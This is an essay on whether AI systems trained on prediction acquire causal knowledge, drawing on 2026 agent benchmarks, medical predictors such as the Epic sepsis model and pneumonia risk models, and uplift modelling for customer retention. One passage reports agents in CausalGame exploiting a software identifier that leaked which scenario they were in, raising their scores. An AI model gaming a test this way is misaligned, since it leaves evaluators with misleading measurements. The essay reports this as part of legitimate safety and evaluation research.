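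The researchers built an environment with five variables, A to E, and a new causal graph in every episode. An expert program set each variable, recorded what changed, and then chose the intervention that would raise a target variable the most. A neural network learned only by imitating records of the expert. In those records D never affected E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated. The researchers then let the network act in graphs where D was the main influence on E. It ran the experiments, used the new link, and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than to simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had given the highest value or following correlations.

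The network had to intervene during the test because observation alone wasn't enough. In a version with ten variables, only five of which mattered in each episode, it learned to experiment on just those five, even for combinations that weren't in its training data.

Lampinen and colleagues found something similar in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. Given a few examples of experiments with explanations, it extended the strategy to new cases. Because the examples showed the model what to do, this is weaker evidence about what it would do unprompted. The small network also had unusually good data, from an expert that always experimented well. Still, both results suggest that developers can't restrict a system's causal knowledge just by never letting it act during training. They would also have to remove the records of other people's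 experiments and the explanations people write about them.

### What prediction requires a model to represent

Training on prediction can also lead a network to represent a situation that its data never describe. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. The researchers then trained small classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal activity. The probes could identify which squares were empty and which colour of disc lay on the others. When the researchers edited the activity to represent a different board position, the network mostly predicted moves that were legal in the new position. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that much simpler probes worked if they distinguished the current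 player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black from white.

The Othello network therefore had a model of the board and used it. But it never had to distinguish observing an event from causing it, which is the hardest part of learning about causes. The list of moves completely determines the board, so there is no hidden confounder, and watching someone place a disc is as informative as placing it oneself.

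Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) found a less complete model in a network trained on simulated orbits. The network predicted the future positions of planets very accurately. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the forces acting on the planets, so they could see which law its knowledge of orbits would lead it to. The forces it produced didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the formula that fitted them best changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

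This result is good evidence that a network can predict accurately without having learned the mechanism. It's weaker evidence about what a network can learn from prediction, because this one could extend an orbit from its shape alone. It would have needed the law to predict what happens if someone doubles the star's mass halfway through, and its training never required such predictions. Predicting text often does require them, since people write about what happened after they changed something.

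### Reciting causes and working them out

Zečević and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known argument that language models don't understand causes, and called the models "causal parrots". People who know that smoking causes cancer write it down, so the words appear together in text, and a model can learn to produce the sentence from that correlation alone. Such a model can repeat causal facts that others have discovered but can't work out new ones.

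Jin and colleagues built the Corr2Cause benchmark to test the second ability without help from remembered facts. Each question lists which of several abstract variables are correlated, and which correlations vanish once other variables are held fixed. The model then has to decide whether a given causal claim holds in *every* causal graph that fits the list. For the phone company, the list would include a correlation between calls and departures that vanishes among customers with the same line condition. It doesn't follow that faults cause calls, because the list is the same for the second company, where calls cause faults.

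The early results supported the sceptics. The benchmark uses the F1 score, which is 100 if a model accepts all the valid claims and no others. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 29, compared with 20 for random guessing. A smaller model trained on the benchmark reached 95 but fell to 55 when researchers paraphrased the questions, so it had mostly learned the questions' wording.

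Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar then tested models trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66 when a single prompt described a standard algorithm for finding causal graphs, and 84 when they split the algorithm into four prompts. The prompts supplied the method, so the scores don't show that the model would have used it unprompted, and they aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's. But applying a causal method to abstract variables takes more than recalling facts about familiar topics such as smoking.

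The parrot argument is also less reassuring about safety than about science, because a recited fact is as useful to a planner as a discovered one. A model that has read that closing helplines doesn't keep customers can avoid the phone company manager's mistake, even if it couldn't have run the study. The difference between reciting and discovering matters mainly where nobody has written down the answer.

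### Agents that run their own experiments

Several benchmarks from 2026 test that harder case by giving the agent a newly invented causal system to investigate. They also score what the agent achieves separately from how well it explains the system.

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asks an agent to study imaginary crystals. The agent receives some measurements and can adjust certain properties of one crystal. It must then predict the resonance frequency of another and state which properties affect which. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. In each, the agent places particles, watches them move, and submits both a program that predicts their paths and an explanation in words.

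In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent designs drones but sees damage reports only from those that return. In one scenario, a working antenna reveals a drone to the enemy, so the drones that return tend to have broken antennas. Strengthening the antenna in response makes things worse. In the repair tasks of *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an agent has 15 experiments to find out why the output of a system such as a greenhouse or data centre has dropped, and which of about 25 controls will restore it.

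| Test and model | Result achieved | Mechanism identified |
|---|---|---|
| CausaLab, six variables, observation only: GPT-5.2 (high) | 92% of predictions correct | Graph F1 score of 0.47 out of 1 |
| CausaLab, six variables, observation and intervention: GPT-5.2 (high) | 80% of predictions correct | Graph F1 score of 0.80 |
| DiscoverPhysics: Claude Opus 4.7 | Average position error of 0.01 | Explanation score of 0.61 out of 1 |
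| DiscoverPhysics: GPT-5.5 | Average position error of 0.002 | Explanation score of 0.59 |
| CausalGame: Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 30 models | 68% of drones survived, where 78–85% was possible | 5–7% of all models' sessions earned credit for causal reasoning |
| ACED repair tasks: GPT-6 Astra | 53% of systems repaired | 43% repaired and correctly explained |

The first row is the clearest case of correct prediction with the wrong mechanism. This can happen because the agent sees all of the second crystal's other properties, so it needs only the equation for frequency. The graph score also covers links among the other properties, which don't affect the answer. An agent that learns only this equation has learned what the task rewards, much like the network trained on orbits.

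A model can also learn which properties matter without learning how much each one matters. When Yang and colleagues kept the graphs but made the equations quadratic, the accuracy of GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, fell from 48% to 24%, while its graph scores held steady or rose. On four-variable graphs, giving the same model a prepared series of well-chosen interventions raised its accuracy to 90% but lowered its graph score.

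In DiscoverPhysics, a model passes a world only if both its predictions and its explanation are good. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of worlds in one attempt and 50% in five, while GPT-5.5 passed 22% and 36%. No open model passed more than 9% in five attempts. Both leading models struggled most with hidden structure, such as invisible particles that pull on the visible ones. GPT-5.5 predicted positions more accurately, but its explanations improved little after the fourth round of experiments. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as the model settling on a law early and then tuning its numbers. However, the two models' explanation scores are too close to rank, and the grader was a language model.

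### Where the investigations go wrong

Agents often stop before checking their conclusions. In CausaLab, they left about half their interventions unused, whether they succeeded or failed. *Can an LLM agent discover a causal law*, the CausaLab team's plain-language account, reports that the final hypothesis matched the agent's data 91% of the time in successful runs but only 46% in failed ones. Adding one step in which the agent compared its hypothesis with its data raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy on four-variable graphs from 48% to 60%.

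Agents also choose poor experiments. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave variables random names and asked agents to find the direct causes of an outcome by buying observations and experiments. Given results from experiments that changed one variable and held the others fixed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases. It did so in 9 when the other variables could also change, which made indirect effects look like direct ones. When it designed its own experiments, it rarely held any variables fixed.

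Across 13 models, Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of errors to gathering the wrong evidence and the rest to misreading it. Their scoring inflates the contrast somewhat, since an agent that never tests a variable has no result to misread. GPT-6 Astra was an exception in that it ran controlled experiments without being told to. In one comparison it identified the right causes every time, but the problem was fairly easy, because the agents could observe every variable that mattered and a textbook statistical procedure succeeded in 299 of 300 trials.

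ACED is harder because it includes hidden causes and misleading records. In one run, GPT-6 Astra tested the right controls in the right direction in 89% of the systems, but tried a working combination and dose in only half. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems that had two independent faults. Claude Opus 5.5 met the full standard of repair and explanation in 17% of systems overall, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in under 4%. Yet Gemini was among the best models on a companion set of questions that named the comparison to make, so answering a causal question seems to be a fairly separate skill from thinking of the right one to ask.

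Chen and colleagues also wrote a simple script that ranks the controls by their correlation with the output and then tests them in turn. It repaired 51% of the systems, almost as many as GPT-6 Astra, but provided little information about why its repairs worked. A system that can experiment can therefore find effective interventions with very little causal knowledge, which is a problem for a safety proposal that relies on withholding that knowledge.

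### The argument from causal confusion

These failures fit a prediction that some alignment researchers made when language models were much weaker. They argued that training on a fixed body of data, however large, leaves a model *causally confused*, meaning that it is wrong about which parts of its environment affect which others.

In their example, people tend to wear shorts and buy ice cream when the sun is out. Suppose a person in shorts buys ice cream 90% of the time on sunny days and 25% of the time on other days, and the model has no data on the weather. In a town where 80% of the days on which people wear shorts are sunny, someone in shorts has a 77% chance of buying ice cream. In a town where 20% are sunny, the chance is 38%. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both towns, without labels to tell them apart, will forecast about 58%, which is wrong for each town. More data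 of the same kind doesn't help, because no single forecast is right for both.

The second half of the argument is that developers then use such models to act. A model that confuses correlation with causation might recommend selling more ice cream by getting people to wear shorts. If people followed this advice, they would be wearing shorts for reasons unrelated to the weather, a situation that the model's training data didn't contain. Something similar can happen when a language model writes a long answer. If it makes a mistake early on, it may treat the mistake as evidence about what a knowledgeable author would say next, which in Pearl's terms confuses its own action with an observation.

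Other researchers made several replies:

- Text is full of causal facts and advice about method, and people also learn most of their science from books. The proponents accepted that models would learn to imitate such discussion, but doubted that they could apply it reliably to new cases.
- A large network can infer the missing variable. A web address or a mention of sunscreen may reveal the weather. The proponents answered that without labels or interventions, a model can't know which of its guesses about hidden variables are correct.
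- The true causal structure summarises a large body of data more compactly than a collection of accidental patterns, so larger models should increasingly favour it.
- A confused model could fail at first and then learn from acting. The proponents considered this the most important open question. They warned that more training of the same passive kind might only replace old spurious correlations with new ones.

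The first reply has held up well, given what models can now do with abstract variables and described methods. The strength of the second depends on the subject. Text usually contains many clues about its setting, but a table of drone damage may contain none, and the 2026 agents still do worst on hidden causes. The last reply limits how far the argument applies to current products. Developers now also train frontier models by reinforcement learning, which rewards the results of a model's actions, so these models no longer learn only from a fixed body of data. The 2026 benchmarks can't separate what a model learned from text from what it learned by acting. Among the language-model results here, only the one for Chinchilla isolates the effect of training on prediction.

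### Whether patchy knowledge is a safety property

Current frontier models are not correlational systems in the sense that the safety proposal needs. They can state the effects of a great many interventions, and the best of them can design a controlled experiment on variables they have never encountered. Even if they do this by following a memorised routine, a routine that works on new variables gives its user new causal knowledge.

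The benchmarks probably understate what models know about familiar subjects, because researchers deliberately designed them so that prior knowledge would not help. ACED assigns causal roles to its controls at random, so knowing how greenhouses work doesn't help a model repair the one in the test. A model advising a real grower or sales team could draw on what people have written about the subject.

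Gaps in a model's causal knowledge could still protect people if they covered the dangerous subjects and lasted. Nobody has shown that they cover those subjects, and there is good evidence that they're easy to fill. Liu and colleagues gave a written five-step procedure to three models that had never run controlled experiments, and the models then ran an average of 2.7 to 4.5 such experiments per task. They still found the right causes less often than GPT-6 Astra, with success rates of 87%, 73% and 40%. In ACED, GPT-6 Astra's rate of explained repairs rose from 41% to 56% when it could see its full history instead of its own notes. A developer who certified a model as ignorant of causes would have to assume that no user would write better instructions or give it a better memory.

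The gaps also don't prevent harmful behaviour that requires little causal insight. Some agents in CausalGame understood the drones poorly and could misjudge the effect of an antenna, but they still discovered that an identifier in the software revealed which scenario they were playing. This leak raised survival on the affected trials by 18.5 percentage points on average before Chen, Chen and colleagues fixed it.

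Unreliability is therefore a more accurate word for this patchiness. It may sometimes spoil a harmful plan, particularly one that has to work the first time in an unfamiliar setting, but it spoils useful plans in the same way. It also makes accidents more likely, since an agent that mistakes a symptom for a cause can recommend a harmful change.

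## Medical predictors that failed when conditions or treatment changed

Hospitals record what happens to their patients, so outside researchers can check how well a medical predictor works in practice. A predictor without causal knowledge can fail because conditions change, for instance when a hospital with sicker patients adopts it. It can also fail, even in the hospital that supplied its training data, because people act on its forecasts and so change the outcomes it learned to forecast. The benchmark studies of causal features could not have detected this second kind of failure, because nobody in them acted on the predictions.

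### A forecast that depended on intensive care

In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The plan was to predict each patient's chance of dying, admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project rejected its most accurate models, which were neural networks.

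On one set of records, the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each feature. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A less accurate method that produced human-readable rules found that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but the doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real, according to the AAAS talk summary *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds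 that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

The rule correctly predicted what happens under the usual care. In slides from a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana says it is a good model for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. Sending a patient home is an intervention on their care, and it removes the reason their risk was low. The decision depended on P(death | asthma, do(home)), but the records gave P(death | asthma).

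The project went ahead with logistic regression. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it. They knew ways to correct the neural networks for asthma too, but they worried that the networks might contain similar errors that nobody could see. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the records of 9,847 of the patients. It again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for much the same reason.

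The researchers caught the asthma error before any clinical trial, so this was a near miss. The explanation for the error relies on the doctors' judgement. It's unclear whether a system built to learn causes would have done better, because none of the 46 recorded features describes the treatment a patient received. A method for learning causes from these records would have lacked the most important variable.

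The doctors supplied the causal knowledge, and the repaired model was still correlational. This suggests that people can sometimes make up for what such a system lacks, if they can read the model and know enough to question what it has learned. Even then, retraining without the asthma feature might not remove the pattern, because the records also list wheezing, which could stand in for asthma.

### The Epic sepsis model

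Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, the health-records software company Epic Systems released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

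In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. They found an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients (Physician's Weekly, 2021). At those rates, about 180 patients in 1,000 stays would get alerts, but only about 23 of them would have sepsis. About 47 other patients with sepsis would get no alert.

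Part of the gap comes from how the two sides counted cases. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would reduce false positives, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. With a higher threshold, the model would also miss more patients with sepsis.

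The model may also have performed poorly because it used antibiotics as an input, which Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) list as a possible reason in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the order is a good sign of sepsis, but an alert based on it comes too late to be much use.

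Evidence also suggests that the model's accuracy depended on where it was used. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a comparison of nine hospitals, which covered more than 800,000 patient encounters according to Michigan Medicine. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Hospitals differ in many other ways, so these factors may not be what lowered its accuracy.

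Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different algorithm that hospitals can retrain on their own records. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time the outside results were similar. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, which had all retrained the second version locally. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues also tested a locally trained version (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested one without local training (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026).

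The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so researchers can judge it once per hospital stay, by whether it ever flagged the patient in time, or judge each score by whether sepsis followed within a set number of hours.

| Version and evaluation | AUC per stay | AUC per score |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (Wong, Otles and colleagues) | 0.63 | – |
| Version 1 at four health systems (Wong, Currey and colleagues) | 0.65–0.84 | – |
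| Version 2 at the same four, trained locally | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 (12 hours) |
| Version 2, trained locally (Dutta and colleagues) | 0.89 | 0.84 (8 hours) |
| Version 2, not trained locally (Tuttle and colleagues) | 0.86 | 0.62 (8 hours) |

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-stay figures overstate the model's performance. Patients without sepsis usually go home sooner, for instance, which leaves less time for false alarms. At the level of individual scores, the version they tested raised about 24 false alerts for every true one. Some of the model's success may also come from clues that doctors have already acted on. Doctors order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, and when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before anyone had ordered one, the per-stay AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

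These evaluations show that a widely used predictor can perform much worse in a new hospital than its developer reported. They don't show how common this is, because researchers chose a prominent product to examine. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them locally, so many failures may be unrecorded. The evaluations also don't show that a causal model would have prevented the problem. The second version is a large improvement, and it is still an ordinary statistical predictor.

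### How accuracy can rise while patients die

In the pneumonia case, acting on the forecasts would have made them less accurate, because more of the supposedly low-risk patients would have died. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a predictor can also do harm while its measured performance stays the same or improves.

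Their hypothetical example is a cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. It trains a model to predict, from how fast a tumour is growing, whether the patient will survive six months. The centre then treats only the patients with better forecasts, who have slow-growing tumours, because it assumes the side effects are easier to justify in people who will live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped. In practice, doctors do use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid treating patients who seem unlikely to benefit.

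Suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour, and radiotherapy has no effect on slow-growing ones. The numbers here are invented:

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Forecast survival (slow, fast) | 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% |
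| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Because the model gives only two different forecasts, its AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of the dead who had fast-growing ones. Before the change, both are 60%, so the AUC is 0.60. After the change, 20 more people die. Of the 80 survivors, 60 (75%) had slow-growing tumours, and of the 120 dead, 80 (67%) had fast-growing ones. The AUC rises to 0.71, meaning the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before.

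The proof covers a model with one yes-or-no feature, in a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. If the hospital starts treating only patients with good forecasts, and the treatment never reduces survival, the model's AUC cannot fall. A hospital that used to treat everyone is now withholding treatment from the group with worse prospects, which harms them if the treatment works. A hospital that used to treat no one is now treating the group with better prospects, which helps them if it works. Neither change can narrow the gap in survival between the two groups.

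AUC can also fall because treatment has improved. If the centre had treated nobody and then begun treating fast-growing tumours, the number of survivors in that group would rise from 20 to 40, while the AUC of a model trained on the untreated patients would fall from 0.71 to 0.60. Withdrawing the model because of this fall would lead to 20 more deaths.

In this simple setting, someone who knows the old treatment policy can interpret the change correctly. A higher AUC means harm if the centre used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with good forecasts, but it means benefit if the centre used to treat nobody. The model contains no information about which case applies.

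A calibration check, which compares forecast probabilities with actual outcomes, would reveal a problem here, because the model still forecasts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours when only 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated before deployment stays calibrated only if the new policy doesn't change outcomes in either group. A beneficial policy would therefore also make the model miscalibrated. Survival below the forecast suggests harm, but the hospital might also have started to receive sicker patients.

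### Retraining instead of causal knowledge

Developers can respond to these failures without a causal model. They usually monitor the forecasts, recalibrate them when they no longer match outcomes, and retrain the predictor on recent records from each site.

Local training is a sensible answer to changed surroundings, and the second Epic model may be an example of its success. But it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from local training, because Epic changed the algorithm and other parts of the design at the same time. Tuttle and colleagues tested a version without local training, which did about as well per stay as the locally trained versions but much worse per score. They caution that their results aren't directly comparable with those of Dutta and colleagues.

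Retraining also takes a lot of data. Dutta and colleagues used about 250,000 encounters collected over five months from a group of nine hospitals. Two were critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, and each handled about 1,000 encounters a month. One of these would need about 20 years to collect as many encounters, although it might be able to retrain with fewer. Each hospital also has to choose its own alert threshold. In the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues, the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another.

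Even after retraining, staff at those four systems would have to assess between 21 and 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that develops within 12 hours. The work of handling false alarms may be part of the reason hospitals are slow to update. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

A model in use can also distort the records that developers need for retraining. The usual research definition counts a patient as having sepsis only if someone orders cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order them, and the patient may then count as a case the model predicted correctly. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. The rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably when the four systems switched versions, which is somewhat reassuring, but the first version had already been raising alerts. The researchers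 wanted to test both models silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

Retraining works poorly when acting on the forecasts changes the outcomes. If the cancer centre retrains its model on the new records, the forecasts become 60% and 20%. They are now calibrated, and the AUC is still 0.71. The centre still withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, but neither check reveals the harm any longer. The new records include no treated patients with such tumours, so collecting more records under the same policy won't reveal the mistake.

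Retraining the pneumonia model could make its forecasts alternate. A hospital that acted on the asthma rule would send asthma patients home, and more of them would die. A model trained only on those records would rate asthma as high risk, so the hospital would admit these patients again and fewer would die. The next model would rate asthma as low risk. Recording where each patient was treated could end the cycle, but the hospital would first have to send some asthma patients home.

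Learning from errors does unacceptable harm here. Suppose 5% of these patients die with intensive care and 15% die at home. A hospital that sent 100 of them home would soon have good evidence that the model was wrong, but about ten more would die than with intensive care. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to vary patients' care just to collect better data. A phone company, by contrast, loses only a few customers while its predictor adjusts.

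Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the predictor and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. This measures the effect of using the predictor without requiring a causal model of the disease. In the radiotherapy example, the trial would show lower survival among patients whose doctors had the forecasts. Some patients would still die before the trial ended, but fewer than if every doctor had used the predictor. The trial also tests only one version of the predictor in particular hospitals, so its result might not hold if the predictor is retrained or used elsewhere.

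To avoid these deaths altogether, someone has to recognise the danger before anybody acts on the forecasts. The doctors on the pneumonia project recognised it for asthma. But nobody noticed the similar patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease until Caruana and colleagues went back to the data about twenty years later.

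## What buyers and regulators ask of AI systems

The argument against correlational systems depends on buyers and regulators demanding robustness. Buyers can also push developers towards causal models by asking for help in choosing actions, since the best choice depends on what each action would change. Companies trying to keep their customers have long wanted this help, so their habits are a fair test of how much causal knowledge buyers demand.

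### Which customers should get the offer

Companies that sell subscriptions have traditionally predicted which customers are most likely to leave and sent those customers a special offer. *Uplift modelling* instead targets people by how much an action would change their behaviour, whatever their risk. *The foundations of cost-sensitive causal classification* (2020) describes this as predicting the net effect of a treatment on an outcome. For a customer with characteristics x, the uplift from an offer is

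P(leave | do(no offer), x) − P(leave | do(offer), x).

At the phone company, 140 of 1,000 customers leave. Suppose the 800 with working lines include 200 bargain hunters who compare prices, and the company can afford to send a discount to 200 people. The numbers are again invented:

| Customers | Leave without the offer | Leave with the offer | Customers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with a faulty line | 100 | 96 | 4 |
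| 200 bargain hunters | 28 | 12 | 16 |
| 600 others | 12 | 24 | −12 |

A risk model would pick the customers with faulty lines, half of whom leave. The discount would save only 4 of them, because it doesn't repair the line. An uplift model would pick the bargain hunters and save 16. Sending the discount to everyone would save just 8, because it would remind some satisfied customers that they could switch. Stochastic Solutions, a vendor in this field, calls people who stay because of the discount "persuadables" and people who leave because of it "sleeping dogs".

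The company can't work out the last column from its old records if it has always sent offers to the customers who looked most likely to leave. It first has to run an experiment on a random sample.

In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) studied efforts to retain customers at two organisations. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. She then used random forests, which average the results of many decision trees, to model how strongly different kinds of customer responded. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*, targeting the most responsive customers instead of those most likely to leave reduced the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points.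 In some cases, targeting the customers most likely to leave made more of them leave.

A discount costs money even when it goes to a customer who would have stayed without it, so keeping the most customers isn't always the most profitable aim. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* therefore ranks customers by how much an offer would change the company's profit. In two further field experiments, this ranking made campaigns significantly more profitable than competing models did.

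### How many firms target this way

Companies seem to have been slow to adopt causal targeting. Fernández-Loría and Provost observed in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) that data-savvy firms routinely ran randomised tests to check whether a campaign worked, but that very few built causal models to choose its targets.

Some large firms have at least experimented with uplift modelling, which predicts how much an action will change a person's behaviour. *A Comparison of Methods for Treatment Assignment* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and colleagues, 2020), three of whose five authors worked at Spotify, compares models that predict outcomes, models that predict effects and models that learn only which action to take. It applies them to playlists meant to keep people listening longer. Fernández-Loría and Provost report that even with more than half a billion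 observations, a model trained directly to choose an action can do better than one trained to estimate effects. The advertising platform Criteo has released data from a randomised test on almost 14 million users for researchers who study uplift. The American Marketing Association lists presentations of Ascarza's work at Facebook, Google, Microsoft and T-Mobile.

This is evidence of interest, but only weak evidence of how these firms run their ordinary campaigns. A company can publish an experiment without ever changing its targeting, or use uplift models for years without publishing anything. The remark about "very few" firms is also five years old and is based on its authors' knowledge of the industry rather than a survey.

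### When an ordinary forecast chooses just as well

Firms that target by plain forecasts may be making a sensible choice. Fernández-Loría and Provost give the example of a company that wants to send an offer to anyone whose chance of buying would rise by at least one percentage point as a result. The company has to sort people into those above and below that threshold, so if it estimates an effect of five points for someone whose true effect is two, it still makes the right decision. *Causal Ordering Without Effect Estimation* (2022) generalises this to any score that helps with the decision, even if it isn't an estimate of the effect.

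Fernández-Loría and Provost tested the idea on Criteo's data, in which 85% of users had been assigned to see an ad. They trained one decision tree to estimate how much the ad raised each user's chance of converting (doing what the advertiser wanted, such as buying). They trained another to predict who would convert without the ad, using only the 15% of users who weren't assigned to see it. The second tree had less than a sixth as much data and no information about how anyone responds to advertising. Yet when they used each tree to choose whom to target in a held-out fifth of the data, the non-causal tree's choices produced at least as many conversions at any given cost.

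This happened because people who were likely to convert anyway also tended to respond more to the ad, and it is much easier to predict who will convert than who will respond. Suppose that, without an ad, 2% of one group and 1% of another buy a product, and that the ad increases each rate by a tenth. The first group is the better target on either measure, but its buying rate is 1 percentage point higher, while the ad's effect on it is only 0.1 points larger. Measuring an effect also requires comparing two noisy rates, one with the ad and one without. Detecting the difference in effects as reliably as the difference in buying rates would take about 400 times as many people.

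Fernández-Loría and Provost expect forecasts of outcomes to be a reasonable substitute when:

- people's outcomes and the effects on them go together;
- the outcomes are easier to estimate;
- the company uses the predictions only to rank people.

The phone company fails the first condition, because the customers most likely to leave are not the ones a discount would persuade to stay. Fernández-Loría and Provost also write that forecasts of outcomes have performed poorly in customer retention, since an offer can drive customers away.

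They make a similar case for confounded data. Companies show ads to the people who seem most likely to buy, so their records exaggerate how well the ads work. An estimate based on these plentiful records may still fall on the right side of the threshold more often than an unbiased estimate from a small, expensive experiment. The bias can even help, for example if it is largest for the people on whom ads work best.

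They still recommend randomised experiments for evaluating a targeting rule, however the company arrived at it. Without the randomised data from Criteo, nobody could have known that the non-causal tree was good at finding responsive users. A company can therefore combine a correlational system with a randomised test, leaving the causal knowledge to the people who design and interpret the test. This is encouraging for the safety proposal because such a company doesn't need a causal system, but it also means that a system with no causal knowledge can be effective at influencing people.

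### Decisions that need only a forecast

Murat Kocaoglu, who researches causal inference at Purdue University, told Communications of the ACM that "you need a causal understanding if you want to make any kind of decisions." Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) dispute this in *Prediction Policy Problems* with two examples. Someone considering paying for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain, but the chance of rain is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella.

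They express the difference with a derivative. Let X be the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. The benefit of a small change in the decision is

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X).

The first term is the direct effect of the decision on the payoff. Its size can depend on Y, as the usefulness of an umbrella depends on rain, so estimating it requires predicting Y. The second term includes ∂Y/∂X, the effect of the decision on the outcome. Estimating that effect requires causal knowledge. The second term is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't affect the weather, so a forecast is enough. The first term is zero for the rain dance.

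Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement. The operation costs about $15,000 and recovery is long and painful, so patients who die soon afterwards benefit little. They used insurance claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. They trained the model on data from 65,395 patients, using 3,305 variables.

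Of all the patients who had the surgery, 4.2% died in that period. Among the 1% the model rated riskiest, the death rate was far higher, at 56% in the paper's text but 43.5% in its table. In a simulation, giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to other eligible patients with typical risk would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year and put $158 million to better use. This reallocation would also postpone surgery for about 38,500 people who would have survived the year.

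The researchers needed causal knowledge even though the model did not. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation might have caused some of them. They also checked whether the riskiest patients might benefit most from surgery, and found that these patients had no more doctor's visits, physiotherapy or injections for joint pain than others. If surgery had made frail patients live much longer, the forecast would have been the wrong basis for the decision.

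Some of the other uses they suggest look less like umbrellas. One is to identify the young people at highest risk so that a programme can help them. This is close to the retention problem, because they may not be the ones the programme would help most.

*The risks of risk assessment* (2024) makes a similar distinction in medicine. It suggests that hospitals could restrict ordinary prediction models to purposes such as psychological support and care planning. If a treatment would change the risk that a model predicts, as radiotherapy did at the hypothetical cancer centre, choosing it is a causal question. Answering that question requires extra data, including when each patient started and stopped treatment and what else influenced those decisions.

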